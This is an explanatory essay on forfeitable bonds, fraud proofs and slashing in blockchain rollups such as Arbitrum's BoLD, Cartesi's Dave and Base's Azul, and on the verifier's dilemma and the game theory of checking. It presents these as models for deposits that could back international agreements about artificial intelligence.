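# Bonds, fraud proofs and slashing in blockchains as models for treaty deposits

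## How a forfeitable deposit deters cheating

A bond, or deposit, is an asset that someone hands over in advance, gets back by keeping the rules, and forfeits if another party establishes a breach. Tenants leave deposits with landlords, and shoppers in many countries pay them on bottles. Deposits are also a standard defence against fraud in blockchain systems. People who do work for these systems, often anonymously, lock up money that a program takes if someone proves they cheated. States used deposits before blockchains existed, including hostages given under treaties and sums held in foreign accounts. Treaty partners and anonymous computer operators pose a similar problem, because neither can be relied on to pay a fine after a breach. This similarity raises the question of whether a third party could hold money or computer chips as a deposit, so that a state would know in advance what it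 would lose by breaking an agreement about artificial intelligence.

### Money that a program can take

A blockchain is a record of accounts and payments that many computers keep in identical copies. The computers follow common rules for adding entries in batches called blocks. Each block contains a short mathematical fingerprint of the one before it, so anyone who alters an old entry produces a copy that no longer matches the others. A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain, with its own balance. When somebody sends it an instruction, the computers all run the same code and arrive at the same new balances. Money paid into a contract can therefore leave only in ways the code allows. The code can be written to return or forfeit a deposit without the depositor's signature or a court order.

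In *Payment Schemes from Limited Information with Applications in Distributed Computing* (Schwartzbach, 2021), each participant first pays the contract the largest sum it could come to owe. After the participants do their business, the contract receives a signal about how they behaved and returns each deposit minus the penalty for that signal. *Enigma* (2015), an early design for a network that computes on private data, used a similar scheme. Every full node (a computer doing the network's work) had to leave a security deposit with a contract, which checked each computation when it ended. A node that lied about its result or quit early lost its deposit, and the honest nodes split it.

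Escrow is an older and broader arrangement in which a third party holds an asset and releases it only on agreed conditions. A smart contract is code that acts as the escrow agent. Slashing is the automatic destruction or confiscation of part or all of a bond after proven misconduct. A referee, which can be a program, a vote, a tribunal or a council of states, decides whether the proof is valid. A program works well as a referee only for facts it can compute, so it can check a sum but not whether a parcel arrived. Designers therefore look for fraud proofs, which are evidence that a posted claim is false, in a form the referee can check with little effort. Where no such proof exists, they rely instead on an "oracle", a service or jury that reports outside facts to the contract and is sometimes wrong.

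### The smallest deposit that works

Let D be the deposit and G the extra gain from cheating rather than acting honestly. Let p be the probability that a cheat forfeits the deposit. The value of p depends mostly on the checkers, who recompute or inspect another party's claim and can challenge it. Let f be the probability that an honest party forfeits the deposit through a false accusation or a referee's mistake. Suppose, for now, that the party cares only about its average payoff.

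An honest party then expects to lose fD. A cheat that keeps its gain even after detection expects G − pD. Honesty does at least as well when −fD ≥ G − pD, which rearranges to

D ≥ G / (p − f).

That covers an irreversible gain. A gain is reversible if detection cancels it, for instance because the system throws out a false claim before paying on it. The cheat now collects G only when it escapes, with probability 1 − p, so it expects (1 − p)G − pD, and the condition becomes

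D ≥ (1 − p)G / (p − f).

A contractor could sell a client's confidential files for $90,000. Checkers would catch half of such sales, and one honest contractor in twenty loses its deposit by mistake. The buyer will not return the files, so the gain is irreversible and the deposit must be at least $90,000 / (0.5 − 0.05), or $200,000, to deter the sale. If the contractor instead sends a false invoice for $90,000, which the client cancels on discovering the fraud, a deposit of $100,000 is enough at the same odds. If the checkers improve until they catch 95 per cent of cheats, with the same rate of mistaken forfeitures, the required deposit falls to $100,000 for the files and $5,000 for the invoice. Better checking therefore lowers the deposit much more when detection undoes the gain. Otherwise, the deposit must be at least as large as the gain, G, even if checking is perfect.

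If p is no larger than f, no deposit of any size works, because honest parties lose theirs as often as cheats do.

Economists derived much the same formula for fines. Polinsky and Shavell's *Public Enforcement of Law* (1998) gives the example of a person who could prevent $1,000 of harm by taking a precaution that costs $700, where the authorities detect one offence in four. The precaution is worth taking if the expected fine exceeds $700, so the fine itself must exceed $2,800, which is G/p when nobody is falsely accused. The size of the harm does not affect this threshold, so long as only those who break the standard are fined. The paper also explains why fining the innocent weakens deterrence, just as failing to fine the guilty does. A person who may lose the money either way has less to gain by behaving.

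Schwartzbach works through a $100 sale between strangers on the internet. The item is worth $50 to the seller, and an oracle that errs one time in ten settles disputes, so p − f is 0.8. As a safety margin, he wants a cheat to end up at least $100 worse off than an honest trader. A buyer who takes the goods and refuses to pay gains $100, so the difference between losing a dispute and winning one has to be $250 (the $100 gain plus the $100 margin, divided by 0.8). The contract therefore takes a $225 deposit from the buyer and pays $25 to a buyer whose complaint the oracle upholds. The $25 exactly offsets an honest buyer's expected loss from wrong rulings. The seller's deposit is about $56. If the oracle erred four times in ten, the same formulas would give deposits of $600 for the buyer and $150 for the seller.

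G is easy to underestimate. *When One Leak Pays Forever* (2026) models a group whose members can together sell a secret once, after which the buyer profits from it round after round, so the deposit has to cover the whole stream of profits. If the contractor's files brought in $90,000 every year, and each year's delay took a tenth off the value of a dollar, G would be $900,000 and the deposit $2 million. The paper proves that when all members post the same amount, each deposit must match the highest gain per member that any coalition large enough to leak could reach. G may also not be a sum of money. Schwartzbach assumes that everything in the game has a price and deliberately leaves out cases where it does not, which is reasonable for a sale of goods but much less so for a military advantage.

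Cryptographers include p in the definition of security. In their "covert adversary" model, corrupted participants may misbehave in any way, but the honest ones catch any attempt at cheating with at least a fixed probability. This minimum is usually called the deterrence factor. Nargis and Hasan, in *Covert Adaptive Adversary Model*, give the usual reason for accepting less than certain detection, which is that such protocols run far more efficiently than ones built to withstand any attack. Detection alone is not enough to forfeit a bond, because in the basic model an honest participant who knows that someone cheated cannot convince a judge. Asharov and Orlandi, in *Calling Out Cheaters*, added a certificate, much like a fraud proof, that the honest participant can publish to persuade outsiders. Schwartzbach combines such certificates with deposits and finds that the deposit grows with the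 safety margin divided by the deterrence factor. Once the margin is large, halving the factor roughly doubles the deposit.

### The largest deposit an honest party will post

On the argument so far, a designer could demand an enormous deposit and almost never check for cheating. In Polinsky and Shavell's example, a $4,000 fine with a 25 per cent chance of detection deters a risk-neutral offender exactly as well as a $10,000 fine with a 10 per cent chance, and the second costs less to enforce. But honest parties have to agree to post the deposit, which limits its size.

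Suppose taking part is worth V to an honest party over the period of the deposit, D. Locking up the money costs the party rD, where r is the return it would have earned elsewhere over that period, as a fraction of D, minus any interest the deposit earns. The party also expects to lose fD to false accusation. It will join only if V covers both, so D can be at most V / (r + f). D also cannot exceed W, the most the party can raise.

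Suppose the work is worth $15,000 a year to the contractor with the confidential files, and the lost return is 5 per cent. Then r + f is 0.10, and the contractor will post no more than $150,000. Deterring the sale of the files takes $200,000, so an honest contractor would turn down the job at any deposit large enough to deter the sale. The $100,000 deposit that deters the false invoice is still within the limit.

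When the gain is irreversible, both conditions can hold only if G/V is at most (p − f) / (r + f), which is 4.5 here. The rate of false forfeitures, f, is especially important because it affects both conditions. Cutting it from one in twenty to one in a hundred lowers the deposit needed to about $184,000 and raises the deposit the contractor will accept to $250,000. Risk aversion complicates this slightly, because it makes a party easier to deter but also more reluctant to post a deposit it could lose by mistake.

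*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) examines W, the limit set by wealth, through people who cause more harm than they can pay for. Someone with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability as a $30,000 one, because they can't lose more than they have. For the same reason, an electric utility with $100 million might build a nuclear plant capable of doing billions in damage. A deposit removes the doubt about collection, since the holder already has the money, but a party still can't deposit more than it has. Requiring a minimum level of wealth also excludes some parties who should be allowed to take part. Shavell imagines a chemical plant that could cause losses of several million dollars, but whose expected losses are around $100,000 because an accident is unlikely. Requiring $2 million in assets would exclude operators who would have been willing to pay the $100,000. Shavell (2005) again finds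 that minimum asset requirements discourage people from taking up harmful activities too readily, but disadvantage those who fall below the minimum.

Insurance is not an easy solution. Shavell shows that full cover from an insurer who cannot observe a client's conduct removes the client's reason to take care, and a bond that somebody else would refund has the same defect. Penalising the act instead of the damage does help. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a substandard chemical tank with a one-in-ten chance of rupturing and doing $10 million of harm. An expected penalty of $1 million for using the tank deters as well as one of $10 million for the spill, and the owner is more likely to have the smaller sum. Slashing works this way when it punishes someone for posting a false claim, whether or not anyone has yet lost money by it.

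### Why employers seldom ask for bonds

The modern economics of bonding starts with Becker and Stigler's *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (1974), which examines how to keep enforcers honest when offenders can bribe them and considers making the enforcers post bonds. The reading notes *Becker Stigler (1974)* (2016) summarise a version in which an official can gain a bribe b and faces a probability p of detection. The government pays wages high enough that the bribe isn't worth the risk, and recovers the expense by charging an entrance fee for the job. The fee works as a bond because the official pays it at the start and earns it back through wages that stop on dismissal. Rasmusen cites the article as a source of the "bonding model" of why well-paid workers behave better.

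Taken literally, the model makes inspection almost pointless. *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle* (Dickens, Katz and colleagues, 1989) sets the gain from shirking at 1 and finds that an employer should ask for a bond of at least 1/p and spend nothing on monitoring. This bond is the first formula above, with G at 1 and no false accusations. In practice, according to figures collected in the paper, about 7 per cent of American private-sector workers outside farming were supervisors or inspectors in 1983, businesses spent some $12 billion a year on security, and up-front bonds were rare.

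Dickens and colleagues argue that lack of cash cannot fully explain why firms don't take bonds from workers, because firms don't take even the small bonds that most workers could afford. Another difficulty is that an employer holding a worker's bond has a motive to accuse the worker of shirking in order to keep it. Sending forfeited bonds to charity would not solve this, because the employer could still threaten forfeiture to extract longer hours or lower pay. Dickens and colleagues doubt that this problem is what stops most firms from taking bonds. If it were, large employers with reputations to protect would pay less than small ones, but they pay more.

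Courts are another obstacle, because English and American judges refuse to enforce a contractual penalty larger than the loss from the breach, and a bond sized for a low p will usually exceed that loss. Becker and Stigler had already argued that heavy penalties for dismissal would lead employees into costly litigation. Dickens and colleagues suspect that unfairness is the most important limit. People in charge of punishment are reluctant to impose one that exceeds the offence, and workers who never meant to steal resent being asked for a bond.

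A smart contract can enforce forfeiture without the judge or the reluctant manager, at least for assets that stay on the blockchain. A council of states ruling on a member's deposit has good reason to be as reluctant as the manager.

Anyone weighing up a deposit scheme, whether a program runs it or a treaty sets it up, needs answers to four questions:

1. What does each party deposit, and who holds it?
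2. What counts as proof of a breach, and who judges it?
3. Who checks, and why do they keep checking? If nobody cheats, checking may earn nothing, a difficulty known as the verifier's dilemma.
4. What does a cheat stand to gain, and does it keep the gain after detection?

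## Arbitrum: bonds and fraud proofs in an optimistic rollup

Ethereum is a blockchain on which anyone can run smart contracts by paying in its currency, ether (ETH). Every computer on the network repeats every calculation, so computing there is slow and expensive. A rollup moves the calculation to a separate, faster chain and posts only a compressed record of its users' transactions on Ethereum. The record fixes which transactions happened and in what order, so anyone who processes it with the rollup's software gets the same balances. Ethereum stores the record but does not execute the transactions in it.

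Users of Arbitrum One, one of the largest rollups, first deposit assets in a contract on Ethereum called the bridge. When they withdraw, the bridge pays them according to their balances on the rollup, so somebody has to report those balances to it. In an optimistic rollup, anyone who posts a bond can make this report, called an assertion, and the bridge relies on it unless someone challenges it within about a week. Checking each assertion by running every transaction again on Ethereum would lose the saving from using a rollup. A mathematical proof could also verify each assertion, but *Dave* (Nehab, Coutinho de Paula and Teixeira, 2024) reports that producing one still takes many orders of magnitude more resources than the computation itself. In February 2025 the three leading optimistic rollups, Arbitrum, Base and Optimism, together held more than $30 billion.

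### One dispute from start to finish

Since 12 February 2025 Arbitrum One has settled disputes through a protocol called BoLD. Before that, only parties on an approved list could post or challenge assertions. Suppose Bob wants to rob the bridge, and Alice runs the ordinary software. Arbitrum's *BoLD*, a technical guide, gives the moves:

1. Bob posts an assertion with a bond of 3,600 ETH. It contains a fingerprint of the rollup's latest block, in which he has credited himself with other people's money. It also contains a fingerprint of the whole series of blocks since the last agreed assertion, which commits him to one version of that history.
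2. Alice's computer arrives at a different final block. She posts a rival assertion with her own 3,600 ETH.
3. Each side splits its history in half and reveals the midpoint. If the midpoints match, the first disagreement lies in the second half, and otherwise in the first. They split that half again, and so on. An assertion covers at most 2<sup>26</sup> blocks (about 67 million), so 26 halvings isolate the first block on which they differ.
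4. Processing one block can take up to 2<sup>42</sup> computing steps, too many to fingerprint individually. The two sides therefore compare up to 2<sup>19</sup> "big steps" within the block. Each posts another 555 ETH to enter this level, and at most 19 halvings bring them to a single big step.
5. A big step contains 2<sup>23</sup> ordinary steps. After a further bond of 79 ETH each and up to 23 halvings, they disagree about one instruction. Both accept the state of the machine before it, and they claim different states after it.
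6. Alice sends Ethereum the data for that instruction. A contract runs it and accepts only the correct result.

So at most 68 halvings reduce a dispute over about 300 billion billion steps to a single step, which is small enough for Ethereum to check. Nehab and colleagues trace the method to the cryptographers Canetti, Riva and Rothblum. Truebit, an earlier system for outsourcing computation, used a similar game.

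The first move commits a player to a history, and every midpoint the player posts must come with a proof that it belongs to that history. This prevents Bob from posting the correct assertion under a second name and then losing on purpose. It also means that if Alice's computer fails, anyone who has worked out the same history can make her next move.

Alice's one-step proof leaves Bob with no moves, but her assertion still has to wait for a timer. Each claim's timer runs only while no rival contests it, and the contracts confirm an assertion once its side has accumulated a full challenge period of uncontested time. That period is 6.4 days, which Arbitrum often rounds to seven. An unchallenged assertion takes one period, and a last-minute challenge can add another, for a total of about two weeks. The governance proposal for BoLD on Goverland adds a two-day "grace period" after any dispute,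 during which a Security Council can intervene if a severe bug is about to cause a false assertion to be confirmed.

Alice gets all her bonds back. Of Bob's bonds, 1 per cent goes to defenders who posted challenge bonds, and the rest goes to the treasury of the Arbitrum DAO, the body of token holders that governs the rollup. Arbitrum's *BoLD FAQ* explains that with a larger reward, an attacker could sometimes profit by posting the honest bonds himself. Bob could then post both Alice's bonds and his own, and recover most of what he forfeited.

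### Why the bond depends on delay

Bob's assertion never reaches the bridge as a confirmed claim, so he steals nothing. His dispute still holds up everybody else's withdrawals, and Arbitrum sets the bond by the cost of that delay. On 23 October 2024 the bridge held about $3.4 billion. Arbitrum assumed a bank run, with every user trying to leave at once, and supposed that the money could earn 5 per cent a year elsewhere. One extra week then costs users

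$3.4 billion × 0.05 / 52 ≈ $3.27 million.

At the exchange rate Arbitrum was using, 3,600 ETH was worth about $9.2 million. At the late-2026 price of about $1,786 per ETH shown in CoinLab's *Ethereum layer 2 rollups*, it was worth $6.4 million. Both sums are well above the cost of the delay, but $9.2 million was less than 0.3 per cent of the money in the bridge.

A $9.2 million bond can protect $3.4 billion because the theft is a reversible gain. The bridge pays only on a confirmed assertion, and one honest checker with enough money for the dispute can stop a false one from being confirmed. By the formula for reversible gains, and assuming no mistaken forfeitures, this bond deters the theft if a cheat's chance of forfeiting it is above about 99.7 per cent. At 99 per cent the bond would have to be $34 million, and at 90 per cent about $378 million. BoLD's low bond therefore depends on near-certain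 detection. Checking costs little, since every Arbitrum node compares new assertions with its own results by default, and Arbitrum estimates that the heaviest computation in a dispute costs about $2.50 on a rented machine. But the protocol itself pays nobody for checking when there is no dispute.

The delay is an irreversible gain because Bob has already had it by the time he loses, so the bond must be at least as large as the value he places on the delay. Arbitrum's $3.27 million measures users' losses, which are only a proxy for an attacker's gain. Nehab and colleagues mention extortion and attacks on a rival's reputation as possible motives, and either could make a week of frozen withdrawals worth more than $9 million to an attacker.

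Honest parties also bear a cost, since their 3,600 ETH earns nothing while it is locked up. Arbitrum Foundation's *Reimbursing honest party service fees in Arbitrum BoLD* puts the compensation at no more than 108 ETH a year, or 3 per cent of one bond, because only one honest party needs to have an assertion bond in place at a time. The foundation runs such a party with the DAO's money. Arbitrum kept the approved list on its smaller sister chain, Nova, which held about $46 million. A bond large enough to discourage delays would have been a significant share of that sum, and a smaller one would have made delays cheap.

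### What the 6.46 ratio measures

Bob can post several false assertions, each with its own bond of 3,600 ETH. Alice is defending one history, so she needs only one assertion bond, but she has to answer all of Bob's assertions at the same time. Each one can force her to post 555 ETH at the next level, and each false claim there can force her to post 79 ETH at the level below. Bob can decline to post anything at the lower level and leave her money tied up.

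The designers' answer was to make each bond between six and seven times as large as the one beneath it. After adding transaction fees, at a very high price for space on Ethereum, Arbitrum calculates that an attacker must spend $6.46 for every $1 the defence needs. An attack costing $1 billion would therefore call for about $155 million from the honest side. The honest side gets its bonds back and the attacker does not, so the ratio understates how badly the attacker does in the end. It shows how much ready money the defence must find. (The FAQ gives a ratio of 10 to 1, which goes with larger challenge bonds totalling 1,110 ETH.)

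A better ratio would require larger bonds from everyone. According to Arbitrum, a ratio of 1,000 would mean a bond of a million ETH, then worth $2.56 billion, to open a challenge.

### Outbidding a defender for space in a block

Alice's moves are Ethereum transactions, and she has to get them into blocks before her time runs out. The challenge period lasts about a week to allow for a worst case in which an attacker controls enough of Ethereum to keep her transactions out altogether. Ethereum's developers usually assume that the community would need no more than seven days to respond by splitting off a version of the chain without the attacker.

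A cheaper way to silence her is bribery. The operator who assembles a block chooses its contents, so Bob can offer more to leave Alice's transaction out than she offers to put it in. Berger, Felten and colleagues (2025), in *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs*, worked out who wins. Three of the four worked at Offchain Labs, the company behind Arbitrum. In their basic model there are T blocks, and Alice must get a transaction into N of them. She bids first in each block and Bob sees her bid before replying. With budgets D for Alice and A for Bob, Bob can guarantee victory exactly when

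A ≥ D × (T − N + 1) / N.

In the proof, Alice bids D/N every time. She pays only when she wins, so she can't run out of money before making her N moves. To stop her, Bob has to match that bid in all but N − 1 of the blocks.

A week contains about 50,000 Ethereum blocks, and an honest party in a BoLD dispute needs at most about 60 moves, so the formula gives Alice an advantage of roughly 832 to 1. If Bob has $10 billion, about what Arbitrum held in early 2025, Alice needs about $12 million. She would offer $200,000 per move, and Bob would have to spend that amount nearly 50,000 times.

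The second model includes the roughly 2 per cent of operators who use Ethereum's standard software, which fills a block with whichever transactions pay most per unit of computation. To keep Alice out of one of those blocks, Bob has to fill almost all of it with his own transactions at her price, which costs about 60 times her bid. This lowers the budget she needs to $5.6 million. A third model, based on a proposed change to Ethereum that would let around 20 operators each put a transaction forward, lowers it to less than $1 million.

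These budgets for Bob are generous, since they assume he would spend everything he hoped to steal. Even so, to be sure of winning against them, an honest checker needs millions of dollars for fees on top of the bonds. Berger and colleagues leave out attackers who open several disputes at once, which could force Alice to make more moves. They also leave out Ethereum's base fee, which rises steeply when blocks stay full.

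### Small defenders and the rival design

Nehab and colleagues, who work for the blockchain developer Cartesi, object that BoLD does not let just anyone defend the rollup, because few people have 3,600 ETH. The ratio of 6.46 also implies that an attacker with about 6.5 times as much money as the defenders could exhaust the defenders' funds, confirm a false assertion and take all the funds in the bridge. They argue that so much money could make a very well-funded attack worth attempting.

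Their alternative, Dave, requires a bond of only 3 ETH. It sorts the competing claims into groups of four and matches each claim against every other in its group in a halving match. A claim that doesn't win its group is demoted, and after 21 demotions it is eliminated. Censorship could make an honest claim lose a few rounds, but an attacker who can block transactions for a week in total, and who needs eight hours of blocking to win a round unfairly, runs out of time before eliminating it. The number of rounds grows very slowly with the number of false claims. In the paper's calculations, multiplying the number of claims by sixteen adds between three and seven rounds.

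Nehab and colleagues compared the designs under an attack costing 3 million ETH, a little over half of what Arbitrum then protected. PRT is Dave's predecessor. A defender who wins recovers the bond and the other spending.

| Design | Defender's bond | Other spending | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dave | 3 ETH | 7 ETH | 5 weeks |
| PRT, single level | 1 ETH | 1 ETH | 22 weeks |
| BoLD, single level | 1,000 ETH | 3,000 ETH | 1 week |
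| BoLD as deployed | 3,600 ETH | 461,539 ETH | 1 week |

Victor Shoup, one of BoLD's designers, replied in *Fraud Proof Protocols* (2025) that a cheap bond makes delay cheap. A single false claim in Dave costs the attacker 3 ETH and adds 1.75 days of delay, without any censorship. In a bank run with a million ETH waiting to be withdrawn, that delay would cost users about 200 ETH.

When a reader asked about an ordinary week, Shoup estimated the cost of delay at only about 1.4 ETH, less than Dave's bond. Delaying one of the occasional withdrawals of 100,000 ETH would cost about 24 ETH. He conceded that the right size of bond was "murky territory". By the same method, a full week's delay in BoLD would cost users about 22 ETH at ordinary rates of withdrawal, so nearly all of the 3,600 ETH bond is there to cover a bank run, which may never happen.

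Shoup also shows that BoLD's large defence budget is partly a product of its three levels. Let T be the attacker's budget, B the bond and P the cost of defeating one false claim. In a single-level version the attacker can make T/B claims, so the defence needs at most

(T/B) × P + B.

The cheapest choice is B = √(TP), which makes the total 2√(TP). With T at 3 million ETH and P at 1.3 ETH, the bond is about 2,000 ETH and the defence costs about 4,000 ETH. If the attacker has four times as much money, the cost of defence doubles, whereas in the deployed version it rises in proportion to the attacker's money. Shoup also describes a bond that starts small and increases with each new rival assertion, so honest parties would lock up very little when there were no rivals.

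Arbitrum uses bonding pools to address the criticism that its bonds exclude people. Someone who sees a false assertion sets up a contract with the correct one. Others don't have to trust the organiser, because they can run the software and confirm that they get the same result before contributing any amount they like. Once the contract holds enough for the bond, anyone can trigger the challenge, and contributors get their money back if the challenge succeeds.

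Pools are a good way to fund a single bond of 3,600 ETH. They are a less convincing defence against an attack on the scale shown in the table, because strangers would have to raise hundreds of thousands of ETH within days. The rollup's own users have the strongest reason to contribute, but the dispute would already have blocked the bridge they normally use to withdraw their money.

### A deterrent without a known case

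No fraud proof appears to have defeated a false assertion on Arbitrum One's main network. Arbitrum links to a replay of real on-chain halvings, but its accounts of BoLD don't mention the protocol stopping an attempted theft. The reader who questioned Shoup about the size of the bond also said that the halving game was "really not happening".

An effective deterrent would produce this record, but so would a system with a serious flaw that no thief had yet found. Before launch, the audit in Code4rena's *Arbitrum BoLD* (2024) found that a dishonest claim could inherit time from the timers of an honest one in a separate dispute, and so win confirmation. In 2026 Optimism repaired a flaw in a fallback system for the same kind of dispute. Optimism's *Vulnerability in Kona fallback proof system* describes a policy of assuming that such bugs exist and keeping other defences ready, including the power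 to cancel individual disputes. Taking a dispute to the end on Optimism requires about 300 ETH in bonds. An attacker would risk that much only if confident of winning, and the power to cancel makes it hard to be confident. On Optimism, as on Arbitrum, people can overrule the program that decides disputes.

### Validity proofs and secure hardware

Base, a rollup from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, began using bonded disputes in October 2024 and later replaced them. According to Base, one dispute could take dozens of transactions and hundreds of ETH in bonds, and the contract that simulated a whole computer was hard to maintain. Its specification also acknowledged that a false result could become final "if challengers cannot fund every dispute". Nehab and colleagues had made the same objection to the Optimism design, estimating that defenders would need funds equal to 51 per cent of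 what the attacker is willing to burn.

The replacement, Azul, went live on 28 May 2026, according to Bankless' *Base Deploys Its Azul Upgrade on Mainnet* (2026). It requires a proof with every claim about the rollup's state, and accepts two kinds. One comes from secure hardware, a sealed part of an Amazon server that reruns the transactions and signs the result. The other is a validity proof, which developers usually call a "ZK" (zero-knowledge) proof. It shows mathematically that the computation is correct, and Ethereum can check it with little work. Withdrawals still take seven days if only one kind of proof supports a claim, but can take as little as a day if both do.

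Normally, the party posting a claim uses only the hardware proof. A wrong signature from the hardware stands unless somebody produces a validity proof against it within the week, so Azul is still partly an optimistic system. The posting party also still puts up a bond, which a successful challenger can collect. Base (2026) describes the arrangement as a step towards using validity proofs for everything.

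Cost is one reason to adopt validity proofs gradually. Shoup estimated in April 2025 that proving every Arbitrum assertion could cost up to $14 million a year. He preferred a hybrid that produces validity proofs only during disputes, with a bond of 0.16 ETH that would cost its owner about $16 a year in lost interest. The hybrid would keep the seven-day wait. It would also need at least one checker to dispute a false assertion, which a system that required a proof for every assertion would not.

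Validity proofs can also have bugs. Celo, another rollup, had to upgrade its main network in 2026 because a malicious proposer could start a proof from a false earlier state. During Base's audit contest, the outside researcher abn06 (2026) reported in *kona three derivation divergence bugs cause tee to attest wrong output root* that the hardware and the validity prover shared the code that reconstructs Base's blocks, so an error there would pass both checks. The researcher rated the problem critical, but the contest's published severity was only "Insight". Whether or not the report is right, two proofs give much less protection than they seem to if both depend on the same code.

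Among the largest optimistic rollups, Base had moved to hardware and validity proofs by December 2026, while Arbitrum's documentation still described BoLD as the way Arbitrum One settles disputes. Optimism released software for settling disputes with validity proofs on 3 December, but Cryptured's *Optimism releases tools for zero-knowledge dispute proofs* (2026) found no evidence that the release had changed withdrawals from Optimism's own main network.

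## Why checkers stop checking

Arbitrum One's bond deters theft only because somebody checks nearly every assertion, yet the protocol pays checkers only after a dispute. This creates the verifier's dilemma. If the bond works and nobody cheats, a checker who skips the work saves money and loses nothing. But once enough checkers skip it, a false assertion can get through.

### The Bitcoin fork of July 2015

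The name comes from *Demystifying Incentives in the Consensus Computer* (Luu, Teutsch and colleagues, 2015), which studied blockchains that relied on miners. Miners race to solve a computing puzzle, and the winner adds the next block and collects a reward. They earn nothing for checking the transactions in each other's blocks, so a rational miner has good reason to accept those blocks unchecked. According to Truebit, whose founder Jason Teutsch co-wrote the paper, its reviews included a "strong reject" before an accident on the Bitcoin network changed the reviewers' minds.

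On 4 July 2015 Bitcoin began to enforce a stricter rule about signatures, after 95 per cent of recent blocks had come from miners who signalled support for it. A small miner with old software soon produced a block that broke the rule. Miners with about half of the network's computing power had said they would enforce the rule, but were building on new blocks without fully checking them. They extended the invalid block into a branch of six blocks, which lasted an hour and forty minutes. Another invalid branch, of three blocks, appeared the next day. Several large miners lost more than $50,000 of income on blocks that the rest of the network rejected.

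Todd (2015), a Bitcoin developer, explained the motive the same day. Waiting to verify a new block delays a miner by between a few seconds and tens of seconds, which matters when profit margins are thin. In *SPV Mining reveals a problematic incentive issue*, Wilcox (2015) argued more generally that any burden of verifying is a reason not to verify, and that the only reason to verify is the risk of building on a bad block.

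The miner who started the fork was careless and wasn't trying to steal, and the network recovered within hours. But these miners skipped a check that took seconds, even though their own income was at stake. Rollups exist to handle heavier computation, so their checkers have more to save by skipping checks.

### A game between an asserter and a checker

An obvious remedy is to pay whoever finds an error. *How to verify computation with a rational network* (2016) suggested this for Bitcoin, with penalties for false alarms. In *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators*, Mamageishvili and Felten (2023) analyzed how well such a reward works in a two-player game. The asserter posts a claim, true or false, with a bond R. The checker decides whether to spend C to check it. A checker who finds a false claim collects the bond. If a false claim is accepted, the asserter gains U, which could be everything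 in the rollup, and the checker loses its own deposit, L.

| | False claim | True claim |
|---|---|---|
| **Checker checks** | checker R − C, asserter −R | checker −C, asserter 0 |
| **Checker doesn't check** | checker −L, asserter U | checker 0, asserter 0 |

As long as C is less than R + L, neither side can stick to one choice. If the asserter never cheated, the checker would never check, and the asserter could then steal U safely. If the asserter always cheated, the checker would always check, and the asserter would only lose the bond. In the game's equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone, the asserter cheats at random with a fixed probability, and the checker checks at random with another.

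Let π be the share of claims that are false and q the share that the checker checks. Checking earns πR − C on average, and not checking earns −πL. The checker is willing to mix the two only if they are equal, which gives

π = C / (R + L).

A false claim earns the asserter (1 − q)U − qR on average, and a true claim earns nothing. These are equal when

q = U / (R + U).

A fraud goes undetected when the claim is false and the checker skips it, so the rate of undetected fraud is

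π(1 − q) = CR / ((R + L)(R + U)).

The earlier formula for reversible gains with no mistaken forfeitures gives the same q, the detection rate at which a bond of R just deters a reversible gain of U. That formula took the chance of detection as given. Here the chance depends on the bond, because a larger bond lets the checker check less often, until cheating is worth trying again.

Mamageishvili and Felten suggest realistic values for a rollup: a check costs $1, the asserter's bond is $1 million, the checker's deposit is $100,000, and the amount that could be stolen is $1 billion. The first row of the table below uses those values, and the other rows change only the bond.

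| Asserter's bond | False claims | Unchecked claims | Undetected false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 1 in 1.1 million | 1 in 1,001 | 1 in 1.101 billion |
| $2 million | 1 in 2.1 million | 1 in 501 | 1 in 1.052 billion |
| $10 million | 1 in 10.1 million | 1 in 101 | 1 in 1.020 billion |
| $100 million | 1 in 100.1 million | 1 in 11 | 1 in 1.101 billion |

Doubling the bond to $2 million nearly halves the number of fraud attempts but doubles the share of claims that nobody checks, so undetected fraud rises by about 5 per cent. It keeps rising until the bond reaches √(UL), which is $10 million here, and then falls. A $100 million bond allows the same amount of undetected fraud as a $1 million bond.

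Raising the checker's deposit (L) works better. It makes skipping checks more expensive without making the asserter less afraid of detection, so cheating falls and checking stays the same. If L rises from $100,000 to $1 million, with the asserter's bond at $1 million, undetected fraud falls by 45 per cent.

All these rates are tiny. At one assertion an hour, the pace on Arbitrum One, an undetected fraud would happen about once in 125,000 years. Mamageishvili and Felten expect it to be even rarer in real systems, because some people check claims out of altruism or to protect their reputation. But the rates rise in proportion to the cost of checking. If a check cost $10,000 instead of $1, one claim in 110 would be false, and about one in 110,000 would be false and undetected.

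Adding checkers doesn't help in this model. The chance that at least one of them checks a claim stays at U / (R + U) however many there are, because that makes the asserter indifferent between true and false claims. Each checker checks less often, since it has to share any reward and can hope that another will check. With twelve checkers, each checks about 44 per cent of claims, compared with 99.9 per cent for a single checker. If there is no fine for missing a lie that another checker catches, false claims and undetected fraud both become nearly six times as common. Mamageishvili and Felten therefore recommend as few checkers as possible, with some spare in case one goes offline.

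### Tsebelis and his critics

Political scientists had already argued about a similar result for police and speeding drivers. The usual economics of crime treats the chance of meeting a patrol as fixed, so it predicts that a higher fine reduces speeding. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, called this the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy", since it treats a rational opponent as part of nature. Police prefer to patrol only when drivers speed. In equilibrium, drivers speed just often enough to leave the police indifferent between patrolling and not patrolling. That rate depends on how much effort patrols take and what they achieve. The fine affects neither, so a higher fine leaves speeding unchanged and reduces patrols. Rewarding careful drivers has the same effect.

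In Mamageishvili and Felten's game, a larger bond reduces cheating only because the checker collects it. Suppose instead that the checker receives a fixed $1 million for catching a false claim and the contract destroys the rest of the bond. Doubling the bond to $2 million then leaves cheating at one claim in 1.1 million, as Tsebelis would predict. The share of unchecked claims still doubles, so undetected fraud doubles too.

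The best-known reply came from Hirshleifer and Rasmusen in 1992. According to Franckx's summary in *Penalty and crime with lumpy choices* (2002), they objected that the police can announce a policy first and keep to it, even when drivers behave so well that patrolling looks wasteful. If they do, penalties matter again. With a $1 million bond, a rollup checker who could commit to checking 99.91 per cent of claims would make every false claim lose money on average. With a $2 million bond, 99.81 per cent would be enough. The larger bond would therefore reduce the checker's work without allowing more fraud.

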